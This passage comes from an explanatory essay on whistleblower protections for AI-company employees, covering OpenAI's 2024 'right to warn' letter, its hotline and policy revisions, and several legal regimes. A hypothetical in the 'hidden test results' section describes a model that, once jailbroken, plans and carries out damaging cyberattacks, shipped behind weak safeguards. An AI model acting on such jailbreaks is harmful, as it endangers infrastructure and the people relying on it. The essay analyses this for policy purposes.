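The breach must be an act that is unlawful under listed areas of EU law or that defeats the purpose of those rules. Breaches of the EU AI Act have also counted since 2 August 2026, under Article 87 of that Act. Before then, someone worried about an AI system had to find a breach of another covered law, such as product safety or data protection rules.

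### The hidden test results

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the differences with a hypothetical case. A company trains a model that outperforms its rivals. A routine internal test then shows that, with a bit of jailbreaking (prompts that get a model past its restrictions), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to bypass, and misrepresents the test results in public. Writing before SB 53, Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee fired for reporting this to a government agency in confidence would have any legal recourse.

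Suppose first that the company had adopted the letter's principles. On Saunders's reading, the employee could immediately say in public that the tests had found a serious danger and that the company had misreported it, because neither fact would help a rival copy the model. She should not make the jailbreak itself public. She could also take the full results to the board, a regulator and the independent organisation. But all of this depends on the company keeping its promise, and a company willing to lie about its tests may not do so.

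The federal bill would protect her well if it passed. The danger is substantial, the evaluators have described it specifically, and she could reasonably believe that weak safeguards were not an appropriate response. The bill would protect her if she told her supervisor, a regulator or a member of Congress, but not if she told a reporter.

SB 53 probably doesn't protect her warning about the danger itself. Damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below the law's $1 billion threshold, although an attack on a hospital or a power grid might injure enough people to qualify. LawAI also reads the law as excluding cyberattacks that a human directs, however large, and in her case a human has to jailbreak the model first.

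She may do better by reporting a breach of law. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee, covered or not, who has reasonable cause to believe that her employer broke the law and reports it internally or to the government. SB 53 added new legal duties. It bars developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but if this danger is too small to be catastrophic, a lie about it may not violate that rule. A large developer must also follow its own published safety framework and may not mislead people about whether it does. If her employer promised in its framework to test for dangerous hacking ability and to hold back a model that had it, she has a breach to report. Her protection then depends on what her employer chose to promise, and a vaguer framework gives her less to report.

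Other laws might help, depending on where she works. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may apply if the company is publicly traded and the false statements misled investors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. New York's general whistleblower law already covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, without a 50-victim threshold.

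An employee in the EU would have to connect the case to a breach of the law, but that looks feasible. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and releasing a model with safeguards known to be weak could well violate that duty. She could report internally, to a national authority or to the European Commission's AI Office. If they did not act in time, or if she reasonably believed the release posed an imminent danger to the public, she could go to a newspaper and keep her legal protection.

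The terms can be defined, but each set of drafters gave something up to do it. The senators kept a broad definition of danger but excluded disclosures to the press. California's legislators narrowed which dangers count, who is protected and who can be told. The Europeans allow disclosures to the press but require a breach of the law. None of these measures lets employees both raise a broad range of concerns and, as a last resort, take them to the public, as the signatories wanted.

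Leaving out the press matters more if the officials on the list can't act, and LawAI doubts that they can in California. The state's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports but has no clear power to make a company change course. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. So even if an employee reported a danger to the right official and kept her job, the company could still release the model.

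## Whether the letter showed that new protections were needed

OpenAI answered the letter on 4 June 2024 by saying that employees already had ways to raise concerns and that its safety record was good. Some outside critics also doubted the signatories' case, arguing that the signatories had disclosed almost nothing that anyone would need protection to say.

### OpenAI's reply

Android Authority's *AI insiders call for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024) gives the fullest version of OpenAI's reply. OpenAI said it was proud of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. It agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and promised to keep engaging with governments and civil society. It said employees could raise concerns through an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee. It also claimed a history of not releasing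 technology until the necessary safeguards were in place, and repeated its support for government regulation and for the voluntary safety commitments it had joined. On retaliation, OpenAI had already given up its non-disparagement agreements, but it insisted on confidentiality because it worried that "bad actors" might misuse what staff disclosed.

Thezvi quoted only the sentences about the track record and the value of debate, and called them a non-response. The full reply deserves more credit. OpenAI had opened the hotline, which it calls the Integrity Line, in April 2024, before the letter was published. As OpenAI described it in January 2026, the line runs around the clock and serves employees who would rather not go to their manager, HR, Compliance or Legal. But the company's Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of possible violations, so a concern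 that someone did not want to take to Legal may still reach Legal, though anonymously.

The committee was a week old. OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May that four directors would lead it (Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive), joined by five of the company's technical and policy heads. They had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board, after which OpenAI would publish an update on the ones it adopted. The announcement does not mention hearing from worried employees, so it is odd that OpenAI listed the committee among their "avenues". Altman would also have been one of the people reviewing any complaint about his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee of the board.

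### The hotline and the second principle

The signatories asked, in their second principle, for a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. The Integrity Line provided some of this.

OpenAI's hotline was anonymous, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) credits it with two-way communication, which lets investigators question whistleblowers without knowing their names. But AIWI found that OpenAI's 2024 policy did not explain who could see a whistleblower's identity. Staff had to trust the company to keep them anonymous, and the letter had asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process so that they would not have to.

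OpenAI says that certain issues "may also be shared" with the board's Audit Committee, so the teams handling a report decide whether directors see it. This avoids the fault in the bad hotline William Saunders imagined, where a single director could identify the caller and bury the report, but it puts several layers of staff between the caller and the board.

OpenAI's reporting line did not send reports to regulators. The company recognises that employees may go to government agencies themselves, and names the National Labor Relations Board, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. All four can act on breaches of the law, but none specialises in judging whether a model is too dangerous to release.

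OpenAI offered no independent organisation. It also did not describe the hotline as open to former employees, whom the second principle also covers and who made up most of the letter's signatories.

Daniel Ziegler, one of those signatories, answered OpenAI's statement on CNN. AIWI quotes him as saying it is "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously the company takes its commitments on safety evaluations, especially under such commercial pressure to move fast. Ziegler had left OpenAI in 2021, so he was an outsider himself. His argument shows why a company's assurance about its own record could not settle the matter, but not that OpenAI was breaking its commitments, since outsiders can't tell that either.

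In July 2024, for example, the Sun Journal reported that an anonymous member of OpenAI's preparedness team said the team had carried out its evaluations for a new product in a single week. The team member said this was enough time to finish the tests, but that the schedule had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its whole approach. Lindsey Held, a company spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful, and that it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. One week may have been enough, but readers could not check without seeing the test plan and the results, and they learned about the schedule only because insiders talked to a reporter.

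### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, around the time it opened the hotline.

In a podcast interview summarised by thezvi, he said he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and key technical secrets from espionage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. He said he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and that human resources then gave him an official warning for doing so and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. When OpenAI later dismissed him, he said, someone told him he was being fired rather than warned "because of the security memo".

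OpenAI's official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. He says the leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. According to him, the only secret OpenAI could identify in it was a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which was already the superalignment team's public timetable. The company also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. He says dozens of former colleagues confirmed that such conversations were normal.

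OpenAI denies the connection. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* quotes its spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, as saying that the company appreciated his concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation". CryptoSlate quotes her as disagreeing with many of his claims, including his description of the company's security. She said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

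Fortune (2024) reports that the memo followed a breach of OpenAI's internal messaging systems by a hacker, which the company told employees about in April 2023. But Aschenbrenner says he had already written the memo when the major incident happened. He may have meant a different incident, or one of these accounts may have the order wrong.

The two explanations of his dismissal could both be partly true. He himself says that OpenAI accused him of leaking and that the memo made the penalty worse. Managers can sincerely believe that an employee broke a rule and still punish him more harshly because he embarrassed them. Outsiders don't have enough of the record to say whether that happened here.

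If his account is right, it strongly supports the second principle, because OpenAI could not have held an anonymous memo against him. It would also mean that the company punished an employee for taking a concern to its own directors, with no journalist involved. But the case does not test the Integrity Line, since he approached the board under his own name.

### From a complaint to a 13-page policy

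In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC. According to AIWI, they alleged that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower law by stopping employees from warning regulators. The exit release that caused the scandal in May allowed signers to give information to government agencies, so on its own it is weak support for the allegation. The SEC has not said publicly whether it took any action.

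Later that month, five senators wrote to Altman to ask what channels staff had for raising safety and cybersecurity concerns, to whom those channels reported, and what happened to the concerns (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They noted that OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers required suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict rules against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself. Outsiders could not easily have answered that in July 2024, because OpenAI had not yet published its policy.

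OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other frontier AI company had done so. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) compared the three-page document with Transparency International's best-practice principles, the EU Whistleblower Directive, and what companies had reported for the AI Safety Index, a Future of Life Institute scorecard. Outside specialists contributed to the analysis and reviewed it, including Wim Vandekerckhove, who convenes the group behind the international standard for whistleblowing systems, and Ashley Gjøvik, who faced retaliation after blowing the whistle at Apple. AIWI liked the policy's explicit ban on retaliation and its coverage of contractors. Its main complaint was that the Legal team ran the process, since a company's lawyers owe their duty to the company. It also found no sign of independent oversight and no commitment to tell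 whistleblowers what became of their reports.

AIWI sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership, who said a revision was already under way. The 13-page revision followed in January 2026. In a preliminary assessment, AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical.

Those counts include partial fixes as well as complete ones. Among the critical recommendations, AIWI calls only one change a direct answer to its feedback. OpenAI now promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it will check again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. AIWI describes the other two changes as partial. The Compliance team now coordinates reports, which reduces Legal's role, and "AI Safety Concerns" are now a separate category, reviewed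 by subject-matter experts and senior leaders and possibly by the Safety and Security Committee.

AIWI also campaigns for companies to publish these policies, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped start the dispute, supports that campaign, so AIWI is not neutral. But its assessment is not hostile to OpenAI, whose policy it calls the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's.

The remaining gaps matter most to someone with a serious accusation against senior people. AIWI found no binding language that would let an employee enforce the promise against retaliation beyond what the law already guarantees, no appeal for someone who disagrees with the outcome, and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. It could not tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and executives, or whether the experts who review safety concerns come from outside the company. OpenAI also left out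 several commitments that California's SB 53 requires, such as the monthly updates and quarterly reports, though it may carry them out in practice. Measured against the second principle, the process is quicker and clearer than in 2024, but OpenAI still promises no independent recipient for concerns.

Using such a channel can even leave an employee worse off. AIWI points to the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* decision, under which the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation doesn't protect people who report inside their company unless they also report to the SEC. This legal gap is a good reason to see a lawyer before calling a hotline. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that the employee had reported internally in more than nine out of ten retaliation cases against companies under federal whistleblower laws. That figure is a weaker reason for caution, because if most whistleblowers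 start internally, most cases would involve internal reporting even if it were no riskier.

The signatories had also addressed AI companies in general, not just OpenAI, and OpenAI's progress is little evidence of progress at the others. When AIWI wrote its assessment, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies, and Anthropic had released one covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

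A written policy cannot show whether the Integrity Line works in practice. Useful evidence would include how many safety reports come in, how many reach directors, and whether the people who made the reports still have their jobs a year later. AIWI found no commitment in the 2026 policy to publish such figures.

### A letter with few allegations

Casey Newton of Platformer warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. The only specific complaint he found was in the accompanying New York Times article, where Kokotajlo said some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Newton thought that people who sign such letters fail to connect their general fears with the products and decisions of the companies they work for.

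Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist who directs a centre for machine-learning safety at Northwestern University, was harsher. In *The Open Letter*, he wrote that he had expected warnings about bias, misinformation and loss of control, but found former employees worrying about "a piece of paper they signed". He accepted that whistleblowers need legal protection, but wanted the signatories to stand up first, as the slaves do in the film *Spartacus*. He asked what they were so afraid of losing and suggested that they could write books.

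Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, whom Google had dismissed in 2021, told Fast Company (*OpenAI insiders' latest open letter is a warning against AI*) that she was tired of open letters and had declined to sign some she agreed with. But she thought this one was different because it dealt with accountability inside the companies, and she did not find it "particularly wishy-washy".

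The obvious reply to both critics is that the signatories were under confidentiality agreements. Newton acknowledged this, and ended by arguing that employees should be able to talk openly about what they see. The book Hammond suggested would breach the same agreements as a leak if it contained the evidence he wanted. He also overlooked the four signatories who still worked at OpenAI, and Kokotajlo, who had expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

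Still, the lack of evidence matters even if confidentiality explains it. Employees would have written much the same letter whether or not they had terrible secrets, and Neel Nanda said he had nothing to warn about. Lawrence Lessig, the group's lawyer, compared a right to warn to fire alarms, which schools install without waiting for a fire. That is a good argument for the first two principles, which place little burden on a careful company. It is less persuasive for the fourth, because a mistaken warning could put confidential information in the newspapers, and critics could fairly ask for some evidence of danger first.

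Three months after the letter, Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a Senate subcommittee on 17 September that for long periods he "or hundreds of other engineers" could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He said the company had pioneered some tests for dangerous capabilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He also said the leaders of the superalignment team, and many of its researchers, had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

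The claim about access controls is much more specific than anything in the letter, and it is consistent with Aschenbrenner's complaint about security. But Saunders gave no dates or documents, so we have only his word for it. His testimony partly supports Hammond's view, because it shows that a former employee could say more than the letter did. But Saunders had already left the company and was speaking to senators at their invitation. He asked them for a clear point of contact and legal protection so that other insiders could come forward more easily.

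Kokotajlo's claim about Bing also looks stronger now than it did at first. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The New Yorker reported the same in April 2026, and added that OpenAI had advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Microsoft first told the New York Times that its Indian tests did not involve GPT-4, and later confirmed that they did. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker article, though the exact date is uncertain.

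So the one specific allegation Newton found was largely right, and the denial that made it look weak was wrong. The allegation is better evidence against Microsoft than against OpenAI, which had opposed the test. The episode also shows how little OpenAI's directors could learn through official channels. Altman did not mention the test at a board meeting, although accounts differ on whether OpenAI's leaders knew about it at the time. An employee informally told one director, Tasha McCauley, about it afterwards.
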